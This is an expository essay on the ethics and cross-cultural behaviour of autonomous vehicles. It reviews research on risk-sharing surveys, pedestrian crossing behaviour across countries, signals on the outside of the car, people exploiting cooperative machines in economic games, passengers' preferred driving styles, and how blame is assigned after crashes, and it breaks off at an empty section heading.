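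Goodall describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Minimising harm means hitting the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find that unfair, so Goodall suggests that the software may have to ignore some information even when using it would reduce expected harm.

### The social dilemma

People might refuse to buy a car that puts them at risk to protect strangers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan tested this in six online surveys, published in 2016 and described in Krügel's dissertation. Participants read about an autonomous vehicle heading for a group of pedestrians, numbering from 1 to 100 in some versions. The vehicle could either stay on course and kill the pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passengers.

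Participants' approval of sacrificing the passengers rose with the number of pedestrians the car could save. They still approved when they imagined themselves or a relative in the car, though much less strongly. But they were much less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers, and preferred one that always protected them. Bonnefon and his colleagues called this the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles, because people want others to use the cars that save the most lives but want their own car to protect its passengers.

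If passengers react to everyday risks in the same way, a company has a commercial reason to make its cars keep away from trucks and drive closer to cyclists. But the passengers in these scenarios were certain to die, whereas in ordinary traffic, protecting somebody else usually increases the passenger's already tiny risk only slightly.

### The experiment in eight countries

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, ran three online studies of what people want from autonomous cars when outcomes are uncertain. Participants preferred the car to weigh how likely an accident was against how bad it would be, rather than simply make accidents as unlikely as possible. This held when the scenario involved only small risks.

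Krügel's dissertation also covers a study that presented the problem visually. In December 2021, 1,807 people in Germany saw a picture of a yellow autonomous vehicle between two other road users and moved it left or right to whichever of 99 positions they thought it should drive in. The researchers told them that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and red bars showed how its probability grew as the yellow car approached either road user. Each person judged one of 29 situations, which differed in the number of people on each side, whether a cyclist was on the right, and whether the participant was in the yellow car.

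On average, people put the yellow car closer to the vehicle with fewer occupants, as in the second column of the example above. They did so about equally whether the yellow car was empty or they were sitting in it. They also seemed to understand that this would increase their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the yellow car.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) repeated the experiment internationally, with almost 11,000 participants in eight countries chosen for their different cultural backgrounds. Participants again positioned a yellow car, with and without passengers. In every country, the vast majority departed from the position that would minimise collisions and took severity into account. The balance between probability and severity hardly differed between countries, and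 the social dilemma disappeared in all eight.

Participants in none of the countries gave cyclists more protection than their vulnerability justified. Suppose a collision would kill a cyclist 10% of the time and a car's occupant 1% of the time. Minimising expected deaths already gives the cyclist's collision ten times the weight. A bonus for cyclists would multiply that weight again, for example because they endanger others less. The German study had found a slight sign of such a bonus, but the international results do not support building one into a car.

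### Whether countries really agree

Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus is easier to reach on ordinary risk than on crashes. The agreement they found is credible because their sample was large enough to reveal a sizeable difference in the overall average between countries. With about 1,375 people per country, and assuming that individual positions have a standard deviation of 20 steps on the 99-step scale, the margin of error on the difference between two national averages is about 1.5 steps.

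The comparison with crash dilemmas is less convincing, because the studies varied different features. The Moral Machine's country clusters differed most over age, sex, fitness and social status, whereas the yellow-car task varied the number of people and the type of road user. Moral Machine visitors, even those from the United States and Japan, also largely agreed about the number of people. Agreement in the yellow-car task may therefore have little to do with replacing certain deaths with small risks. A better test would put a child on one side of the car and a pensioner on the other, to see whether national differences over age persist when the outcome is uncertain.

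The sliding scale may also hide some disagreement. The German study started the car at a random position, so if some participants barely moved it, their answers would average out near the middle in every country. If 30% did this, a true difference of 10 steps between two countries would shrink to 7. National averages can also match while people within each country disagree.

Choosing a position shows what people think the car *should* do, but the original surveys on the social dilemma found that people could approve of a car's behaviour and still refuse to buy it. Someone who moves the yellow car to the right is approving of a small risk to an imaginary self, and gives up nothing by doing so. To show that the dilemma has gone, researchers would have to offer people a choice between two cars, one of which exposes its passengers to slightly more risk, and preferably give that choice real consequences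 for them.

Companies may be able to make automated cars safer for other people while asking passengers to accept only slightly more risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared three ways of planning a car's movements in simulation. An egoistic car considered only its own risk, an altruistic car put other people's risk first, and a collective car considered everyone's. The collective car accepted slightly more risk to itself than the egoistic car did, and greatly reduced the risk to others. The altruistic car did worst in total because it took on so much risk itself.

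The eight-country experiment is a better guide than the Moral Machine to how cars should account for the number of people at risk and their vulnerability, because it deals with the small risks that cars divide among people on every journey. It supports starting with the same rule everywhere, under which cars weigh the severity of harm as well as its probability and count passengers and strangers equally. Cars following this rule may still drive differently from place to place. On a road full of motorcycles, more people are exposed and a collision is more likely to kill them, so the car would leave wider gaps than on a road full of large cars.

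### Risk against delay

Moving a car sideways takes no time, so the yellow-car task could not measure how much delay people would accept for extra safety. Many settings depend on that trade-off. Goodall gives the values that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015: $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those values, a second of one person's time is worth about as much as a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of preventing a death.

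Suppose a car with one passenger could wait either two seconds or ten for a pedestrian who may step off the kerb. The extra eight seconds are worthwhile if they lower the chance of killing the pedestrian by more than about 3 in a billion. If three more cars are queuing behind, each with one person inside, the threshold rises to about 13 in a billion. A car that places the same values on time and life everywhere would therefore set off sooner in a crowded city than in a quiet one.

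A poorer country might put a lower price on both time and life. If it halved both, the thresholds would stay the same, because they depend only on the ratio between the two prices. If people there valued time more relative to life, the car should wait less. Many of them may also reject trading safety for time at all, since the pedestrian bears the danger while the people in the cars save the time.

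## Deciding when the machine should give way

How long an autonomous vehicle should wait for a pedestrian at the kerb depends on how likely she is to step out. Her decision depends partly on whether she thinks the car will stop, which she has learned to judge from the drivers in her city. A setting that works in one country can therefore fail in another, even if people in both have the same values and want the same level of safety.

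### A problem of coordination

In a Moral Machine dilemma, the people in the road can't do anything, so the car's choice alone determines who dies. But when a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing at the same time, the pedestrian can also choose whether to go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the encounter ends well. If both wait, they waste time, and if both go, they may collide. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because the best move for each depends on what the other is likely to do.

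It would be clear who goes first at a crossing if drivers always stopped, or if pedestrians always waited, as long as everybody followed the same custom. The two customs aren't equally fair, since the pedestrian has more to lose from a mistake, and at marked crossings the law usually requires drivers to stop. But a car that obeys the law where most drivers ignore it can put pedestrians in danger. Suppose it stops at a zebra crossing, but the pedestrian doesn't trust it and stays on the kerb. After a few seconds the driver behind pulls out to overtake, just as the pedestrian decides to cross.

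*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions for driving software, describes what a driver should do at a crossing without lights in six countries. Pedestrians have priority in all of them, but the descriptions differ in how far pedestrians can rely on it. A British driver should slow early and stop before the pedestrian has stepped off the kerb. An American driver should yield to someone who intends to cross, though practice varies between cities. In China the driver should yield and also watch for people and electric bikes that start across late. In India the law gives pedestrians priority but compliance is weak. These are the researchers' own descriptions, not counts of how often drivers stop, so a company would still have to measure that at the crossings it plans to use.

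### How long people wait, and which gaps they use

A gap is the time between one vehicle passing and the next one arriving. Gap acceptance is the decision to take or refuse a gap when crossing the road or joining traffic, and the critical gap is the shortest one a person will accept. Researchers can't observe the critical gap directly, so they record which gaps people take and which they refuse, and infer that it lies between the two.

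Separate studies in Japan and Germany had suggested that Japanese pedestrians used gaps in traffic of about 16 seconds and Germans used gaps of five or six. Sprenger, Hell and colleagues checked this in *Cross-Cultural Behavior Analysis of Street-Crossing Pedestrians in Japan and Germany* by putting 60 people in Tokyo and 60 in Saarbrücken on the same virtual street. Participants wore headsets and could walk freely within an area of nine metres by eight. The virtual cars drove at 30 km/h and stopped only for people at a zebra crossing.

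| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap accepted | 5.94 s | 6.11 s |
| Average gap refused | 4.07 s | 4.80 s |
| Median wait before crossing | 10.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Walking speed on the road | 1.43 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Average wait at a zebra crossing | 2.95 s | 4.55 s |

The difference had shrunk from ten seconds in the earlier research to 0.17 seconds, the time a car at 30 km/h takes to travel 1.4 metres. If the figures are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would have used longer gaps than a randomly chosen German participant about 61% of the time. The earlier researchers had watched different streets with different traffic, and people on a quiet road will often cross in a 16-second gap because one happens to come along.

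The two groups differed more in hesitation. The Japanese participants turned down longer gaps, waited longer and abandoned 119 attempts to cross, compared with 56 for the Germans. Twenty-three Japanese participants failed at least once to cross within a minute, compared with only one German. Some of this may reflect age, since the Germans came from a university and averaged 25 years old, while the Japanese came from the general population and averaged 36.

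The waits at zebra crossings matter most for a car's settings. If a car stops at a crossing and drives on when the pedestrian hasn't moved after three seconds, about half of the Germans and more than 90% of the Japanese would typically still be on the kerb, based on the averages and spreads that Sprenger and colleagues report. To cover the typical waits of 95% of people, the car would have to stay for about 4.9 seconds in Germany and 6.3 in Japan. The virtual waits probably include the time the cars took to brake, so a company should measure its own, starting from the moment its car has stopped. Still, a local setting can handle a difference of one or two seconds.

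In both countries, participants in the experiment waited for longer gaps when virtual companions crossed safely, but did not copy companions who took risks. The number of companions made no difference in either country, which contradicted a common idea about Japanese conformity. Sprenger and colleagues had expected the number to influence the Japanese participants more.

Evidence on obeying the rules is weaker. Sprenger and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2% to 7% of Japanese pedestrians broke traffic rules, compared with 5.8% to 39% of Germans. Those ranges overlap slightly, and the German one is so wide that the choice of street must matter at least as much as the country. A car approaching a green light has to be ready for pedestrians crossing on red in both Tokyo and Berlin, though it should meet fewer in Tokyo.

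### Dashcam video from 124 countries

Researchers have begun to compare pedestrians across countries using videos that drivers upload of their journeys. *Pedestrian Planet* (Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy, 2025) used software to analyse more than 4,000 hours of this footage from YouTube. The software detected pedestrians, tracked them across the frame and estimated distances from the average height of people in each country. Excluding places with too little footage or fewer than 100 crossings left results for 124 countries and territories.

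People stood still for an average of 3.2 seconds before stepping into the road, with a low of 1.6 in China and a high of 6.4 in Qatar. People in Indonesia, the Philippines and Cambodia all waited more than five seconds, while people in Austria waited about two. Crossing speeds ranged from 0.88 metres per second in Chile and Japan to 1.69 in China.

On film, Japanese pedestrians walked more slowly than Germans, at 0.88 metres per second against 1.10, but in the virtual-street experiment they walked faster. Both results may be right, because the conditions differed. The people in the experiment were under 50 and had to get out of the way of cars that would not stop, while the film shows people of all ages, often at crossings where they had no reason to hurry. Software that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds therefore needs the walking speed for that kind of crossing, since a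 national average could make its predictions less accurate.

Identical averages can also hide different behaviour. People in Bangladesh and the Netherlands both waited about 3.4 seconds on average, but Alam and colleagues suggest that Dutch pedestrians can rely on clear priority at well-built crossings, while Bangladeshis look both ways for a usable gap and may stop halfway to let a vehicle pass. A car that slowed gently would reassure a Dutch pedestrian but might leave a Bangladeshi one unsure whether the gap was about to grow or close.

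The amount of film also varied widely between countries, with 708 hours from the United States and 39 minutes from Niger. In Japan the average wait was 2.5 seconds longer by day than at night, which is probably a bigger difference than a comparison of similar streets would show between Japan and most of Austria's European neighbours. Some crossings had traffic lights, so a long pause may only mean that the signal was red. *CROWD* (2026), which describes the collection of videos, warns that people choose what to upload and that many dashcam collections consist largely of accidents and near misses. A company could use the national figures to decide where to look more closely, but not to set a waiting time.

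### Signals on the outside of the car

A human driver can wave a pedestrian across. Many engineers want driverless cars to use lights, symbols or sounds on the outside of the car instead, but a signal that people in one country understand may confuse people in another.

One virtual-reality experiment tested whether a light signal helps pedestrians tell if a driverless car will stop. The 82 participants, in Mountain View, Mannheim and Shanghai, stood at a virtual roadside while a driverless BMW approached at 40 km/h, and pressed a button once they thought they knew whether it would stop. When it did stop, a slowly pulsing band of light raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 87% among the Americans and from 64% to 86% among the Germans. It made no clear difference in Shanghai, where some participants took the pulsing for a warning or a decoration. The researchers also suggested that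 pedestrians in China may not look for a sign that a car is about to stop, because drivers there seldom stop for them.

Signals made it harder for people to tell when the car wasn't going to stop. Without them, more than 90% of people in each country understood that it would drive on. An icon intended to mean "stay back" reduced this to 69% in the United States, and a fast-pulsing light reduced it to 83% in Germany. The figures also fell in Shanghai, though the drop for each signal could have been due to chance. Wrongly expecting a car to stop could be fatal, while wrongly expecting it to drive on wastes a few seconds, so a car should signal only when it is giving way.

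In *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, Wesseling (2025) looked for signals that could work across borders. In an online survey, Germans and Americans preferred displays on the car, while Chinese respondents were more open to messages on a wearable device or through augmented reality. In later virtual-reality tests, symbols borrowed from existing road signs and markings worked well in both China and Germany. Pedestrians did better with signs and drivers with road markings. Wesseling recommends building the same hardware for every country and changing the message content in software.

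### Cars that only look driverless

Researchers study how people react to driverless cars on real streets by hiding the driver in a costume that looks like an empty car seat. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020) tested this method on 130 people in the Netherlands, after it had been used with American and Mexican pedestrians. The Dutch also changed their behaviour when the car seemed to have no driver. Groups looked at it for longer than people walking alone did, but looked at an ordinary car for less time. Li and colleagues compared their results with the American and Mexican data and concluded that the method works in Europe too.

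These studies mostly show curiosity. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Currano and others in Mexico, in which some pedestrians were playful around the car. Both reactions will probably fade once driverless cars are common.

People also can't treat a machine differently until they notice it is one. Berge and colleagues had 37 Dutch cyclists ride past a plain grey Toyota four times, twice with its driver hidden. Only 30% mentioned afterwards that the driver had been missing. When the team told them to look for a driver, they correctly identified whether there was one 93% of the time. A robotaxi with sensors on its roof and a company name on its doors is easier to recognise as self-driving than the Toyota, and people who recognise it may also know that it will brake.

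### Taking advantage of a machine that cooperates

The transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians have no reason to wait for a car if they know it will stop for anyone who steps in front of it. However, people let human drivers go first every day when they do not have to, and it is an open question whether they do the same for machines.

Earlier experiments in Western countries suggested that people are less cooperative with machines than with other people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played games for money with either a human or an artificial partner. Participants expected both to cooperate, but were more willing to take advantage of the artificial one.

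*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 604 Americans from the earlier research with those of 600 people in Japan, recruited through a website for small paid jobs. Each person played one game, once, after learning whether the other player was a human or an artificial agent.

In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both choose at the same time. They get 70 each if both cooperate and 30 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 100.

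The researchers give a traffic version of the second game. A broken-down truck has narrowed the road, and two cars approach from opposite ends. If both slow down, they can squeeze past each other. A driver who expects the other to slow down can push through and save time, but if both try it, both have to stop.

| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with a machine | US, with a human | US, with a machine |
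|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second player's choice in the Trust game is the clearest test of exploitation, because that player already knows the other has cooperated. Three-quarters of American players repaid a human's trust, but only a third repaid a machine's. Among Japanese players the drop was ten percentage points, which could be due to chance.

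Guilt followed the same pattern. People who had taken advantage of a cooperative partner rated how guilty they felt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting a machine. The Japanese averaged 2.5 after exploiting a machine and felt about as guilty after exploiting a human. This may explain why fewer of them exploited machines, but people gave their ratings after seeing the outcome, so the experiment can't show that guilt changed anyone's choice.

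### When trusting pays

The Trust game also shows how much reciprocity a cooperative machine needs. Let $p$ be the probability that the second player repays trust. A first player who trusts gets 70 points with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, while one who stops gets 30 for certain. Trusting pays on average if

$70p > 30$, that is, if $p > \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$.

A machine in the first player's position would average $70 \times 0.56 \approx 39$ points in Japan and $70 \times 0.34 \approx 24$ in the United States, so it should trust people in Japan and take the safe 30 in the United States. But both countries are close to the threshold. With about 70 second players in each group, the margin of error is 11 or 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as 44% in Japan or as high as 45% in the United States.

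The points could stand for seconds saved at the broken-down truck. A car that waits until the road is clear saves 30 seconds. One that enters slowly and leaves room saves 70 if the oncoming driver does the same, and none if that driver pushes through. A car that always enters slowly and gives way corresponds to a first player who always trusts. By these figures, in Japan it would do better than a car that always waits, but in the United States it would do worse.

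The threshold changes if being exploited costs more than lost time. Say that a driver who pushes through also forces the car to brake hard, and that the scare and the small risk of a crash are as bad as losing another $c$ seconds. Trusting then pays if

$70p - c(1-p) > 30$, that is, if $p > \dfrac{30 + c}{70 + c}$.

With $c = 30$ the threshold is 0.60, and the Japanese figure of 0.56 no longer reaches it. A company can't program a car with the 0.43 from the experiment. It has to measure how often people make room on the streets where the car will drive, and how bad the outcome is when they don't.

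None of this affects emergency braking, because a car must brake for a person in its path however rarely people reciprocate. The calculation applies to courtesies the car could withhold, such as letting a driver in from a side street or slowing for someone who is still deciding whether to cross.

Walking in front of a car also differs from both games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who refuses to cooperate does better whatever the other player does, but a pedestrian who steps out gets hurt if the car doesn't stop. Fear of being hit makes people wait for human drivers, whatever they feel about fairness, and a car that reliably stops removes that fear. Japanese people's guilt might then matter more, because little else would hold them back.

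### How far the Japanese result goes

Karpus and colleagues show that people in Japan exploited machines less than Americans did in the Trust game, but people in Japan may still exploit machines. Japanese second players' true cooperation rate could plausibly be up to about 26 percentage points lower with machines than with humans. The researchers estimate that the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a Japanese effect of the size they observed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries could have been due to chance.

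The samples were online workers playing for a bonus of at most 200 yen or two dollars. The Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021, and the American answers came from the earlier project, so the difference in dates may explain some of the gap. Nobody benefited from the machine's points, but a robotaxi usually has a passenger who loses time when someone cuts in. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when a human would get the money, so people might show more courtesy to an occupied robotaxi than to an empty one.

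An earlier study, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2019), found a bias against machines that was as strong in Japan as in the United States. Its 945 participants played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner with a face on the screen. They believed the partner was either a human or a machine, but it was always the same computer script. When the face looked as if it came from the other country, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with supposed humans and 34% with supposed machines. This bias disappeared when the face matched the participant's own country, or when the face smiled after both players had cooperated and showed regret after the partner had taken advantage of the participant.

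Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, ran a laboratory experiment in Spain in which the artificial player acted on behalf of a real person. People cooperated with it as often as with humans when they played once, but less often when they played repeatedly, even though a person stood to benefit.

A simple division between Japan and the West is doubtful. LMU's *Philosophy* (2025), a press release from the Munich university where Karpus works, says that people in the United States and Europe exploit robots more than people in Japan. But Karpus and colleagues collected no European data for the comparison. Their paper cites earlier evidence from Britain, and Spaniards who played only once behaved more like the Japanese than the Americans. The paper also cites a Chinese study in which people considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated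 vehicle than one with a human driver, so East Asia isn't uniform either.

Repeated games are closer to life near a robotaxi depot, where the same people meet the same fleet every day. In both experiments with repeated games, people cooperated less with machines under at least some conditions, and half the players in one of those experiments were Japanese. Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might become common in Tokyo long before New York or Berlin. A company launching in Tokyo can hope that people will be more courteous to its cars, but it should not base its schedule or the cars' settings on that.

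### The driving style passengers want

Passengers' preferences about driving may conflict with what people on the street want. Tolbert and Nojoumian (2026), in *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars*, asked 157 people how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive, including its speed, lane changes and overtaking. They turned the answers into scores from 0 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive).

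| | People surveyed | Own driving | Preferred self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Germany | 66 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Panama | 41 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

On average, people in all three countries wanted the car to drive more gently than they do themselves, although the American difference could easily be due to chance. Panamanians wanted the gentlest car, and the preferences of Americans and Germans were too close to tell apart.

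Tolbert and Nojoumian conclude that companies should adapt driving style to the region, but their samples are too weak to justify much adaptation. They recruited most of the Americans and Germans through a website where people swap survey answers, and the Panamanians through friends of friends. About two-thirds of the Americans were men, while about two-thirds of the Germans were women. The differences between countries mostly remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. But they made 15 comparisons between pairs of countries, and Panama's preference for a gentler car would not have been statistically significant if they had corrected for all 15 together.

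People who distrusted artificial intelligence wanted a car to drive clearly more gently than they did, while those who trusted it were content with a car that drove as they did. If passengers come to trust the cars, their preferences may change within a few years, which would make a national setting based on today's answers out of date.

Tolbert and Nojoumian also cite an experiment by Basu and colleagues in which people said they wanted a car that drove like them. In a simulator, they preferred a much more cautious style, which they mistook for their own. A company would learn more by letting people try three driving styles than by asking them to describe one. But it would still learn only what passengers think, and they may enjoy pulling away quickly from a crossing when this alarms a pedestrian who has just stepped off it.

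### Too timid and too assertive

A car that insists on long gaps can drive perfectly well on quiet streets and hardly move on busy ones. If vehicles pass at random, on average $\lambda$ of them per second, a car that needs a gap of $T$ seconds to pull out will wait on average

$W = \dfrac{e^{\lambda T} - 1 - \lambda T}{\lambda}$

seconds for one. The exponential makes the wait climb steeply in heavy traffic.

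| Gap the car needs | Average wait, one vehicle every 5 s | Average wait, one vehicle every 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 2 s | 6 s |
| 6 s | 6 s | 19 s |
| 10 s | 22 s | 124 s |

A car that needs a ten-second gap waits 22 seconds in the lighter traffic, which is tolerable. When traffic doubles, it waits more than two minutes, and so does everyone behind it. Human drivers edge forward until somebody lets them in. A car that never edges forward has to wait for a long enough gap, so a setting chosen for an American suburb may leave it stuck in the centre of a dense Asian city.

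Residents of Wuhan made similar complaints in 2024, after the technology company Baidu put hundreds of robotaxis on the city's roads. They said the cars drove too slowly, stopped for no obvious reason and held up rush-hour traffic. The service's Chinese name includes the word for radish, and local people nicknamed the cars "silly radishes". Taxi drivers who feared for their income had another reason to complain, but other drivers held up by the cars did not.

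Waymo has faced the opposite criticism. In 2025 American newspapers reported that its cars in San Francisco had become more assertive, changing lanes faster and hesitating less around pedestrians. The company said this helped the cars fit in with busy traffic, where too much caution can also cause disruption. Some passengers and pedestrians found the change unsettling. People had grown used to cars that always held back, and pedestrians who rely on this are in more danger when a software update makes the cars more assertive.

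Both faults leave traces in the recordings that the cars make anyway.

| What to look at | If the car is too timid | If the car is too assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent stopped | Much longer than human drivers at the same junction | Shorter than careful human drivers |
| Other drivers | Sound their horns, overtake, cut in | Brake hard or swerve |
| Pedestrians | Wave the car on, or step out at very short gaps | Step back, stop halfway, or let the car pass when they have priority |
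| Likely source of complaints | Drivers in the queue behind, passengers who arrive late | Pedestrians, cyclists, nervous passengers |

Crashes are too rare to reveal either fault quickly, and a low number of near misses can be misleading, because a car will have few if pedestrians always jump back when it approaches. A company should therefore count how often people yield to its cars when the law gives them priority. Complaints are also hard to compare, since a driver in a blocked queue knows whom to blame and may ring the city, while a pedestrian who waited an extra five seconds probably won't complain.

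Exploitation takes longer to appear, because people have to learn what the car will do. To detect it, a company can record the gaps pedestrians accept in front of its cars and human-driven ones at the same crossing, in the first month and again in the sixth. If the gaps shrink only for the company's cars, people are probably learning that those cars always stop, but if they shrink for every vehicle, something else about the street has changed.

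## Predicting whom people will blame after a crash

A company's self-driving cars will eventually hit somebody, however carefully it sets their gaps and waiting times. People in different countries may then assign blame differently. Experiments can help the company predict whom people will blame, but few of them compare countries.

### Cause, blame and liability

The word "responsible" has at least three meanings after a crash. Causal responsibility concerns whose actions or failures caused the crash. Moral blame concerns who deserves criticism for it, which also depends on what they knew and could have done. Legal liability concerns who must pay compensation or face punishment under a country's statutes.

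*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) gives the example of a driver whose car loses a wheel. She causes the damage that follows, but she isn't to blame if she drove carefully and had the car checked regularly. Her insurer may still have to pay for the damage.

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how many parties can share responsibility for a crash. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports that the software detected the need to brake a few seconds before the crash but did not brake. The backup driver braked too late. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) adds that Herzberg was jaywalking at night on an unlit stretch of road. An observer could therefore blame the car, Uber for developing the software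 or for running the test, the backup driver, or Herzberg. Prosecutors charged only the backup driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Judging machines and humans for the same mistake

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave people short stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. Some participants read that a human was driving and others that the car was driving itself. In the first study, 198 people each read six stories, set either in simple situations or in complex ones that demanded more skill. The second study, in which 317 people each read five stories, added novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stopped vehicle. Participants rated the driver's blame and causal responsibility separately.

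The researchers had reason to expect people to make allowances for machines in novel situations, which are hard for software, and to be stricter with them in complex situations that call for quick calculation. Instead, people blamed machines more than humans in both. In the first study, people also blamed machines more in simple situations, but the second study's results for simple situations were inconclusive. Ratings of causal responsibility followed almost the same pattern as ratings of blame.

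The difficulty of the situation affected blame more than whether a human or a machine was driving. In the second study, average blame for humans and machines together was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. The published statistics imply that people blamed machines only about five or six points more than humans.

These participants thought mistakes slightly more likely from a machine than from a person, which counts against the explanation that people expect machines to drive better and are disappointed when they don't. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard whatever they expect of them, though they had no data to test this. Their participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs, included people from Britain but weren't a representative sample of any country.

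In two German-language experiments with 360 and 755 people, *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023) also found that people judged autonomous vehicles more harshly than human drivers. Participants saw an unavoidable crash in which either the person in the car or one, two or five pedestrians died. They rated the driver's choice from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). Human drivers averaged 3.64 in the first experiment and 3.39 in the second, compared with 3.18 and 2.86 for autonomous vehicles. People favoured choices that saved more lives whether a human or a machine was driving, so they seem to have applied the same principle to both but rated the machine lower.

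These ratings measure approval of a deliberate choice, while those of Franklin and colleagues measure blame for a mistake. Both show the double standard, but not every experiment does. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found in three studies that blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether that party was a human or a machine. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers, but that other research has found that people blame artificial agents less than humans. Makers of delivery robots therefore can't assume that the results for cars apply to their machines.

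### When a human shares the driving

People may not blame the machine more if a human was also supposed to prevent the crash. Awad, Levine and colleagues found that when a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, whether the human had made the first error or had failed to correct the machine's. Cosmos' *Blaming the driver in a 'driverless' car* reports that the researchers worried the public might react too little to such crashes.

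*People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes experiments led by Peng Liu at Tianjin University in China. Participants assigned more blame to the automation and its manufacturer when the automation caused the crash than when a human driver did. They also thought the victim should receive more compensation. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, though the two may seem opposed. The earlier finding concerns crashes in which both parties erred, while Liu's experiments compared crashes with different causes. The two findings don't reveal a difference between countries, since the researchers told people different stories.

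In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people take into account that a human supervisor may have had little chance of preventing a crash. They recruited 250 licensed drivers through the survey website Prolific, but the paper gives no breakdown by country. In the story, a car has driven itself successfully for a long time when it meets a situation it can't handle and tells its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails, and the car crashes. Each participant read one of five versions, in which Robyn had been watching the road, choosing a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday.

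Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over. On a 100-point scale, they rated Robyn's awareness about 46 points lower when she was distracted than when she was attentive, and they also rated her ability to avoid the crash lower. But people who thought her less able to avoid it did not hold her less responsible. In the researchers' model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points lower than Robyn's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower than hers. Whether she had chosen to look away or her mind had wandered made no clear difference.

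Long periods of watching a machine that rarely fails make people inattentive, so the design contributes to Robyn's lapse, even if Robyn agreed to supervise and should have done so. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb blame for a system they had little control over. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about the research on attention, and it is unknown whether doing so would have changed their answers.

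Distraction also seems to be a problem in practice. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found distracted driving among the causes of 28.7% of crashes involving partly automated vehicles and 9.8% of other crashes. Journalists may look harder for a distracted driver when a car has automation, so the true difference could be smaller.

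### Level of blame and extra blame

If researchers describe the same crash to people in two countries and ask them to rate blame from 0 to 100, they have to separate how much people in each country blame anyone from how much more they blame a machine than a person.

| | Human driver | Machine | Extra blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Country B | 40 | 55 | 15 |

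People in country B are 20 points more forgiving than people in country A of both a company's autonomous cars and human taxi drivers. In both countries, the cars receive 15 points more blame than the human drivers, so the company has no reason to expect B's public to treat its cars more like human drivers than A's public does. It would miss this if it looked only at the ratings of its cars.

Taking the difference removes a habit of marking everything lower, as in the comparison of driverless taxis with e-readers and toothbrushes, but it doesn't correct for people in A using a wider range of the scale. Suppose everyone in A multiplies their ratings by 1.5, so that a 60 in A expresses the same opinion as a 40 in B. A's 15 points of extra blame are then only $15 / 1.5 = 10$ points on B's scale, and people in B have the stronger bias against machines. To check for this, researchers could also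 ask about crashes that don't involve automation, some with an obviously guilty driver and some with an innocent one, and compare the gap between the two sets of ratings in each country.

Detecting a national difference in extra blame takes a large sample, because the calculation combines four averages. With 200 people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error is

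$1.96 \times \sqrt{4 \times \dfrac{30^2}{200}} \approx 8$ points.

A survey of 800 people could therefore miss a real difference of five points.

### Comparing Japan, the United States and Germany

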